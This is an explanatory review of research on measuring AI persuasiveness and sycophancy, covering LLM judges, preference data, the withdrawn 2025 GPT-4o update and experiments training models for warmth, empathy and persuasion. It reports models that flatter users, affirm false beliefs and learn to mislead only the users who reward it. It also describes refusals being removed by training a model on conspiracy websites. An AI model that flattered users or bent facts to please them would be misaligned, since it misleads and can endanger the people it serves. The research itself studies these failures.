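### The choice of persuadee

Some models are much easier to persuade than others. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six and found that the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant. If a persuadee gives in to everyone, the test can't distinguish a good persuader from a poor one. In the harmless-request test, the persuadee accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist.

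The choice of simulated persuadee can also change which persuader looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two persuadees, an ordinary language model and one built around a Bayesian network, which represents beliefs as linked probabilities. A naive persuader scored +0.076 against the ordinary model and −0.069 against the network, and the ranking of frontier models also depended on the persuadee. An LLM judge rated the network's behaviour as more human-like (81.3, versus 64.7 for the ordinary model), but this rating also comes from a model rather than from people.

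Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two of their tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee, and the rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on which of the two models is used, but it doesn't show that either model responds as people do. In the forum study, models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so two persuadees may produce similar rankings because they share the same errors. A single model can also give conflicting results when it plays different characters. In the meat test, the rankings from an easily persuaded persona and a hard-to-persuade one correlated at −0.30, a conflict hidden by the pooled score.

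### Reporting automated persuasion scores

A report should name the task alongside the score, as in "It persuaded GPT-4.1 mini of a false factual claim in 40% of attempts." If the report says only that the model "scored 40% for persuasiveness", readers may assume that it would do as well at winning votes or soliciting donations. The report should also give the instructions to the persuadee and any limit on message length, since either can change the result.

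Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, including indirect refusals such as correcting a claim instead of defending it. In practice, that means publishing the share of requests the model complied with, its success rate on those requests, and its success rate on all requests. A company deciding whether to release a model with its safeguards in place needs the overall rate. Anyone worried about those safeguards failing needs the success rate on the requests the model complied with, although those may have been the easier ones.

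They also recommend measuring the same models' general capability and reporting how closely the persuasion scores follow it. For a single new model, a developer could at least show whether persuasion rose more than its capability would predict, based on earlier models.

No single task measures persuasion in general, so an evaluator should choose several that match the risk being studied. For fraud, a test in which money changes hands is more relevant than one based on essay writing, and a second fraud test is worth adding because even the manipulation tests gave conflicting results. If results conflict, the report should list them separately instead of averaging them. Repeating part of the work with another judge and another persuadee shows how much the ranking depends on them. For harmless tasks, such as arguing for eating less meat, researchers can run the same conversations with people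 to see whether the ranking holds.

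## Testing whether a score rewards agreement with the user

An empathy score may rise when a reply endorses the reader's view or leaves it alone, whereas a persuasion score rises when the view changes. People tend to like having their opinions confirmed, and a user who reads "you're right" may rate the rest of the reply more kindly. An outside rater has to guess how the user would feel, and may reward agreement because a worried person would usually rather hear yes than no. A rater who shares the user's mistake may also see no reason to mark down a reply that agrees with it.

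The two warm garlic replies, A and B, open with the same sentence, which acknowledges the user's feelings without endorsing any claim about garlic. Their scores for empathic communication should therefore be similar, even though only A goes on to endorse the claim.

Items such as "validated" and "affirmed" make it hard to test whether a score rewards agreement, because they don't specify what the reply should validate. One rater may think of the user's fear and another of the user's belief. When the items on advice and effort are excluded from the marks guessed earlier for the Perceived Empathy scale, A's whole lead over B comes from "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted".

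Instructions for LLM judges can also reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". Those for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers picked 20 values that were likely to cause this problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

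### Agreement in human preference data

Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies. In an early study of what those choices reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how far each feature predicted people's choices:

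$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature affects which reply people prefer. If the replies differ only in one feature, with a weight of 0.24, people should prefer the reply that has more of it about 56% of the time.

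That is roughly the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found, since no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. All 23 features together predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in pairs held back for testing, but the analysis does not break that figure down by feature, so it doesn't show what share of preferences agreement explains.

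Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement with false beliefs, using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model for Claude 2, a program trained partly on human choices to predict which reply people would like, scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction, like Reply C, is short and explains nothing, so length and detail may account for much of that figure. The sycophantic reply usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, although it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the people who held the beliefs, so some probably chose the sycophantic reply because it convinced them.

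Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled whether the user's claim was valid before comparing replies in three datasets. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the more agreeable reply was preferred and how often the less agreeable one was.

| Pairs | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
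|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The most common result in every dataset was a tie, with both replies equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. Their conclusion fits two of the datasets well, but in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the preference was much stronger for invalid claims about morals and relationships, which are common in conversations where people want support. Some of these subsets may contain little more than 100 pairs, so a single figure could be off by about ten points. The differences between datasets still suggest that how readily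 raters reward agreement depends on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

### When affirmation is excessive

Some affirmation is good support. A widow who says the evenings are the worst part does not need to be corrected, and a measure that counted every "of course you feel that way" as sycophancy would give the best replies lower scores. Researchers therefore need a way to tell when affirmation goes too far.

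One test compares models' replies with people's. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. It can occur even when a question has no correct answer, unlike agreement with a false claim. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with those of Reddit users and professional columnists. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60% for the humans.

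Human advice is a debatable standard. In one request, a married woman with a baby wanted to be more confident about making friends. A human told her to join a group for mothers, while DeepSeek began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. *ELEPHANT* counts that opening as validation, but it would earn points on most empathy scales. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation may be helpful in a case like hers. Their measure of validation would probably flag both A and B in the garlic example, while their measure of framing should flag only A, so framing is more useful for separating a feeling from a claim.

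Another test uses cases in which people have already judged the user to be in the wrong. On the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. In 2,000 posts whose writers were voted at fault, models protected the writer's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. But a model may disagree with the vote because it applies different moral standards, not because it tends to agree with users.

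To rule this out, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers had won the vote and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, shouldn't clear both parties. On average, the models told both parties they had done nothing wrong in 48% of pairs. Of the tests, this one best shows that the user's position drives the verdict, but a story told by the guilty party tends to leave out the worst details. A person who saw only the retold version might also find its narrator blameless, so some of the 48% may be due to the retelling.

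A third approach is to label the claim itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use separate labels for claims that are valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, for religious or value-based claims, and for personal experiences that nobody else can verify. Their automatic grader, which checks whether a reply failed to challenge something that needed challenging, matched human judgements on about 92% of 299 replies. This approach works well for factual claims, such as those about garlic, but the label for "my partner doesn't care about me" depends on the annotator's guess about a relationship they have never seen.

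### How people rate affirming replies

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by many of the same researchers, tested how affirmation affects people's judgement. In two of its three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from AmITheAsshole and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or, like the forum, found it wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The percentages compare people who got affirming replies with people who got critical ones.

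| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, author's label varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

For the first experiment, the researchers kept GPT-4o's affirming replies and had it write critical ones in the same style, using the arguments of human commenters. They then produced a second version of each reply that sounded like a close friend. Whether a reply was affirming or critical changed people's judgement. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply.

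According to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% higher for quality in both the first experiment and the live chat, and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They did not rate empathy, but they did rate moral trust, which comes close to warmth because it included whether the model was considerate, genuine and full of goodwill. Moral trust was 6% higher in the first experiment and 9% higher in the live chat.

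The preprint's estimates also suggest that the effect of agreement on trust depends on tone. In the first experiment, affirmation raised moral trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the wording was neutral. The adjustment for friendly wording was −0.63, so affirmation seems to have added almost nothing when the reply was friendly. If so, a warm correction such as Reply B might be trusted almost as much as Reply A. The estimate is imprecise, though, and even with friendly wording, people were slightly more willing to return to the model that had affirmed them.

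The live chat experiment can't show how a reply like B would do. One model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People may have preferred the first partly because the second condemned them. Without a balanced model in between, the experiment can't separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of condemnation.

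Asking raters to watch for bias is unlikely to solve the problem. Participants described the affirming model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and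 more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It calls this an early assessment and publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI got good results from its automated tests and from an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because users seemed to like the model. But the A/B test relied on much the same evidence of what users liked as the new reward signal did,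 so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them too much.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

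Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and could block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

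In its earlier account, OpenAI also promised more personalisation. Letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT may be harmless, but giving a model information about the user can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 percentage points on average. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

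### A paired test for agreement

A researcher can test whether an empathy score rewards agreement by changing the user's belief and the reply's verdict while keeping everything else the same.

1. Choose topics on which people have strong feelings but the facts are settled. Write each user's message in two versions. In one, the frightened user says that their father can skip his tablets because garlic works. In the other, the same user asks whether garlic could replace the tablets.
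2. Write two replies that differ only in their verdict. Both might begin with the sentence that Replies A and B share. One continues "Garlic can do the work of his tablets, so it's safe for him to stop," and the other "Garlic can't do the work of his tablets, so it isn't safe for him to stop." The original Replies A and B won't do, because B is longer and gives extra advice, while A promises relief.
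3. Pair both replies with both messages, and show each rater only one combination per topic. An LLM judge should score each combination in a separate run.
4. For each topic, subtract the score of the correct reply from that of the false one, once for each version of the message. Then subtract the gap for the open question from the gap for the stated belief.

The last step matters because the false reply is also better news. A rater might prefer it even if the user had expressed no opinion. If $F$ is the score of the false reply and $C$ the score of the correct one, the effect of agreement is

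$$(F_{\text{belief}}-C_{\text{belief}})-(F_{\text{question}}-C_{\text{question}})$$

These empathy scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

| False belief | Belief stated: false reply | Belief stated: correct reply | Question asked: false reply | Question asked: correct reply | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic can replace blood pressure tablets | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
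| Antibiotics cure flu | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Giving up sugar cures cancer | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| People with type 1 diabetes can stop insulin once they feel well | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Antidepressants that haven't worked in three days never will | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **5.6** | **4.9** | **5.2** | **5.0** | **0.5** |

When the user states the belief, the false reply scores 0.7 points higher. When the user only asks, it scores 0.2 points higher, perhaps because it is better news. Subtracting this leaves 0.5 points for agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9 based on five topics. Adding raters would make each topic's figure more precise, but the topics would still differ. If other topics vary as much as these five, it would take about 45 in total to narrow the interval to 0.1 points either side.

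The result can help interpret a comparison between chatbots. Suppose chatbot X endorses the user's false belief in 40% of such conversations and chatbot Y in 10%. Endorsing the belief adds 0.7 points, so X gains 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21 points, over Y by doing so more often. If X leads by 0.25 points on these conversations, almost all of its lead comes from endorsing false beliefs rather than from acknowledging feelings better. Real models can differ at least this much in how often they agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a test in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong answers between 46.6% and 95.1% of the time, depending on the model family.

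Researchers should measure how often each chatbot gives in to users under the conditions in which people use it, including any stored information about the user. They should also collect replies the same way users do. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from chatbots' own websites or apps with replies from the interfaces that programmers use, and reports that social sycophancy differs between them.

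A judge could pass the test by marking down every reply that agrees with the user. To detect this, researchers can add a third version of each message in which the user is right. For example, the user might be frightened because their father has swapped his tablets for garlic, which they know won't work. The correct reply now agrees with the user, and it should score at least as well as it did when the user only asked. If it scores lower, the judge is penalising appropriate support.

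Real recipients would make the best raters, but researchers should not tell worried people that their father can safely stop his medicine. They can use outside raters for medical topics and real recipients for harmless mistakes, such as a wrong belief about a friend's favourite film. It also helps to ask the outside raters afterwards whether they think the claim is true. If only those who believe the garlic claim prefer the false reply, better-informed raters would fix the problem. If the others prefer it too, they are probably predicting what the user wants to hear.

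That prediction may be accurate, since some users would feel more cared for after being told they were right. In that case, the score is a fair measure of perceived empathy but a poor measure of how well the reply acknowledges feelings. Comparing the effect of agreement on each item shows which items to split. If agreement raises "affirmed" by a point but hardly changes "cared for", the researcher can replace "affirmed" with two questions, one about whether the reply accepts the user's feelings and one about whether it accepts the user's claim. Only the first would count toward the empathy score.

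## Using warmth or persuasiveness as a training target

An LLM judge that gives slightly higher scores to replies that agree with the user does limited harm when a researcher uses it to compare two finished chatbots. This bias matters more when a developer trains a chatbot on the judge's scores, because training repeats the scoring thousands of times and adjusts the chatbot each time.

### How a score becomes a target

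One of the two main ways to train a model for a quality such as warmth is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect replies that have the quality, often by having another model rewrite ordinary replies, and train their model to make each word of those replies more probable. The model learns whatever the replies have in common, so if the rewrites are warmer but also shorter, it will learn to write shorter replies too.

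In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a program gives each one a score, called a reward. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same message and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

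Suppose the reward for each garlic reply is its total on the Perceived Empathy scale, excluding the items on advice and effort. The marks guessed earlier then give these results.

| | A: warm, agreeing | B: warm, correcting | C: curt, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 40 | 36 | 10 |
| $A_i$ when the model writes all three | +0.85 | +0.55 | −1.40 |
| $A_i$ when it writes only A and B | +1 | −1 | |

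At first, training makes both warm replies more likely. Once the model stops writing curt replies, B is the worst in the group, and training makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a gap of 4 marks as much influence as the much larger gaps had before. The model ends up telling people that garlic works, because that is the only remaining difference that raises the reward.

### Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment

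Ibrahim and colleagues tested the first method, supervised fine-tuning. They started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They sorted these into six kinds of request, such as factual questions and creative writing, and sampled each kind equally to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy.

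The researchers trained five models on the rewrites: Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) and GPT-4o. The replies became warmer according to both the word-probability measure described earlier and human raters. Most of the increase came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

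The researchers used four tests with checkable answers. They took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medicine). The fourth test, Disinfo, has 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, as they would in a chat, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and tests.

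The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, said how much was at stake or suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
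| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect, since the results for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from those for plain questions.

Warmth training raised error rates by 11 points when users stated a false belief and by about 7 points when they stated no belief. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as in the paired test for agreement, attributes about 4 points to sycophancy. The other 7 reflect a general loss of accuracy.

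The abstract's figure, a rise in error rates of "10 to 30" percentage points, cannot be derived from these averages. The article does not show how that range was calculated, but it may describe individual models under the worst conditions. The models did differ a lot. On a chart of accuracy losses for three of them, the scale runs to 25 points for Qwen but only 6 for GPT-4o. Better estimates for a typical warm model in this study are 7 points on plain questions and about 12 on the hardest ones.

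The researchers also write in the article's introduction that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. This is a relative increase, equal to a rise of 11 percentage points if the original models were wrong about 27% of the time.

### Controls for other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two general tests, MMLU and a set of maths problems called GSM8K. Warm and original models scored about the same, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

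Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter replies contained more errors. But the error rate was just 0.32 points lower for each additional 100 characters, so the 143-character difference accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

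The most informative control was "cold" training, in which the researchers had the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. If the old ChatGPT conversations or the training process had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of conditions. In the 2025 preprint, which had cold versions of only Qwen and Llama, the figure was about 90%, so the contrast is probably weaker for GPT-4o.

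Finally, the researchers tested the same three models with instructions to be warm in the system prompt instead of warmth training. Accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller than those of training and varied more between models and tests.

These controls make it hard to attribute the errors to the training process, at least in the larger models. They don't show that a warm tone by itself causes errors, because the rewriting may have changed more than tone. The instructions asked the model to validate users' feelings and comfort them gently when giving difficult information, which could easily lead it to soften a correction. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, but if 2% of all the rewrites had softened a correction, a sample of that size would have had about a 36% chance of including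 none of them. A developer who used the same instructions would presumably get the same errors, but one who wrote better examples of warm disagreement, like Reply B, might not.

The results may also not apply to current commercial chatbots, because all five models date from 2024 and companies use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rarely combine sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question in one message. However, they trained the models on ordinary conversations, and a companion app might train on much more emotional ones.

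### A challenge to the result

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the training data did more harm than the warmth. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that the Oxford study lacked, a model trained on the original, unrewritten replies. They also made a third version whose tone varied by topic: direct for maths and facts, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models on each version, all with about 8 billion parameters.

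The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points, averaged here over the three models.

| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. For these models and tests, warmth made little difference.

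This doesn't refute the Oxford result, because the two studies differ in ways that could hide an effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. A model that picks a letter has little room to soften its answer, and the Oxford models also did about as well on multiple-choice MMLU after training as before. Shi and colleagues also trained more heavily, with about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and twice the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. Heavier training could make a model forget so much in general that any effect of tone is hidden. The Oxford team didn't run the cold control on its two smallest models, so some of their errors may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from warmth.

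In the new study's sycophancy test, a user gives an opinion on philosophy, language research or politics, and the model is then asked for its own. The three models already chose the user's answer at least 93% of the time before any training, so the test could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy.

A second experiment in the same study supports the Oxford result more than the paper's title suggests. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Training on it did much less general damage, even when the replies were warm. But all three warm models became less honest under pressure, as measured by whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to.

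| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Tone chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the warm version came last every time. The measure is also unstable, since honesty scores more than doubled in every version of Qwen that the researchers trained on the larger dataset.

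Their experiments with system prompts suggest that the kind of warmth affects accuracy at least as much as the amount. On GPT-4o-mini, the Oxford instructions, which ask for the style of a close and supportive friend, raised the empathy score from 3.67 to 4.34 out of 5 and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. Another prompt, which told the model to make emotional connection its highest priority, raised empathy further, to 4.73, but lowered accuracy only to 72.0%. The scoring program accepts only exact answers, so it may have marked some right answers wrong because the friendly prompt changed their phrasing.

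On the small Llama, the Oxford prompt lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. These losses are larger than the Oxford study's average, and this time they showed up on multiple-choice questions. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised both accuracy scores above their starting levels and modestly increased empathy.

Shi and colleagues also tested accuracy with emotional users by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions. Emotion lowered accuracy on some tests, especially medical reasoning, where the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it referred people to crisis services instead of answering. In the Oxford study, emotion had reduced accuracy more in the warm models than in the untrained ones, but Shi and colleagues did not find this consistently. Their main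 results average the four emotions, only one of which had widened the gap between warm and untrained models in the Oxford study, and their questions did not combine an emotion with a false factual belief. Neither study tested a leading model from 2026.

### Rewards for empathy

Studies that use reinforcement learning for empathy tend to report much better results. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model with the simulated recipient from *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. The model talked to the recipient for up to ten turns, and its reward was the recipient's final emotion score divided by 100. The model's instructions were to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

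The best version planned each reply before writing it, and its score on the simulator's own benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models. Its general abilities barely changed: maths went from 77.8 to 76.6, coding from 26.7 to 28.0 and following instructions from 70.4 to 68.6. But the main comparison doesn't test factual knowledge, with or without emotional users, so it can't show whether the model gets more facts wrong, as the Oxford models did even though they kept their maths scores.

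The changes in the model's behaviour give some reason for concern. During training, it increasingly used praise and what the researchers call deep empathy, and it gave little advice. Their definition of deep empathy includes disclosures by the supporter that agree with the client's view. A model could therefore show more deep empathy by this definition if it told the frightened user that garlic had worked for its own father.

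The gain also seems to depend on the simulator. DeepSeek-V3 played the character in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what DeepSeek-V3 in particular responds well to. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the finished model on the third version of EQ-Bench, which uses a different judge and different scenes. The model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the untrained Qwen. Running the untrained model eight times and keeping the best score gave 61.6. EQ-Bench asks for more analysis than a friendly chat does, which may explain part of why the gain was so small, but a model that had become nearly six times better at empathy should have improved more.

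PERM itself is a reward that tries to prevent hollow empathy. The model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge scores whether the analysis understands the user ($r_{\text{res}}$), whether the reply expresses that understanding ($r_{\text{exp}}$) and whether the user would feel supported ($r_{\text{rec}}$). It also scores the general quality of the reply ($r_{\text{bys}}$), marking it down for flattery, repetition and inaccuracy. All four run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

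$$r=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}+0.5\,(r_{\text{bys}}-1)$$

The first term is a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. If the reply's general quality is 0.6, the penalty subtracts 0.20, leaving 0.34.

Training with PERM raised the Qwen model's EQ-Bench score to 66.6, and more than 70% of participants in a blind study preferred the trained model's replies. PERM's three evaluations cover emotional intelligence, everyday conversation and users' preferences, so they don't show whether the replies stayed factually accurate.

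Shi and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by following the PERM recipe with a different judge and then running their full set of tests. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but accuracy on TriviaQA and honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points. TruthfulQA didn't change and MedQA rose slightly. This was one run of one model, and the TriviaQA result again depends on exact wording. Still, the penalty for inaccuracy did not clearly protect factual recall, perhaps because the judge had no reference answers to check against. The researchers did not give this model their emotional questions, so accuracy with emotional users has not been measured for any of the empathy rewards discussed here.

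*EmoLLM* (2026) points out that most such rewards are rules of thumb or score one reply at a time. They therefore give a model little guidance on how to reason over a whole conversation. A reward for a single reply also can't account for what the user does the next day.

### Rewards from users

Feedback from real users avoids the simulator's errors but introduces their own. Someone who presses thumbs-up right after reading a reply usually doesn't know yet whether the advice was good. The frightened user may reward Reply A tonight and find out about the blood pressure a month later, when nobody is collecting ratings. OpenAI suspected that such feedback had contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

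Ibrahim and colleagues list a 2025 machine learning conference paper by Williams and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, among studies in which training on human preferences can make a model seem more helpful while making it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues' own result suggests that preference training isn't necessary for this to happen, since they used no user ratings.

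An average score can hide the problem if users differ. Suppose 95% of users reward corrections and 5% reward agreement. A model that can distinguish the two groups by their messages will get the highest reward by correcting the first group and flattering the second. A test on typical users would find almost nothing wrong. Developers therefore need to look separately at the users most likely to reward a bad answer, such as those who are distressed or already convinced.

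### Training for persuasion

Models can also be trained to be persuasive. In *Levers*, choosing among replies with a reward model made small models more persuasive, but fine-tuning them on successful conversations barely helped. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern when they added training stages one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

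The model refused to write more persuasively, even in a version that other developers had altered to refuse less. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to prefer the one that had changed people's ratings more.

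Researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to one of five groups. Everyone read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models' texts were tailored to the reader.

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
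| Plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Plus preference training | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added only 0.03, which was not significant. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so preference training might have helped almost as much as fine-tuning. Dalmiere and colleagues also point out that both stages used the same data, which may have left little for the model to learn in the second.

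Fine-tuning on claims and arguments may have taught the model to do the task rather than made it more persuasive. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on conspiracy websites may write something that resembles a web page instead of arguing for the assigned claim. Earlier research on model size found that task completion explained much of the apparent difference in persuasiveness, but this study didn't measure task completion. GPT-4 also did no better than a neutral text, which is inconsistent with the larger experiments described earlier and suggests that the texts or the measure were unusual in some way.

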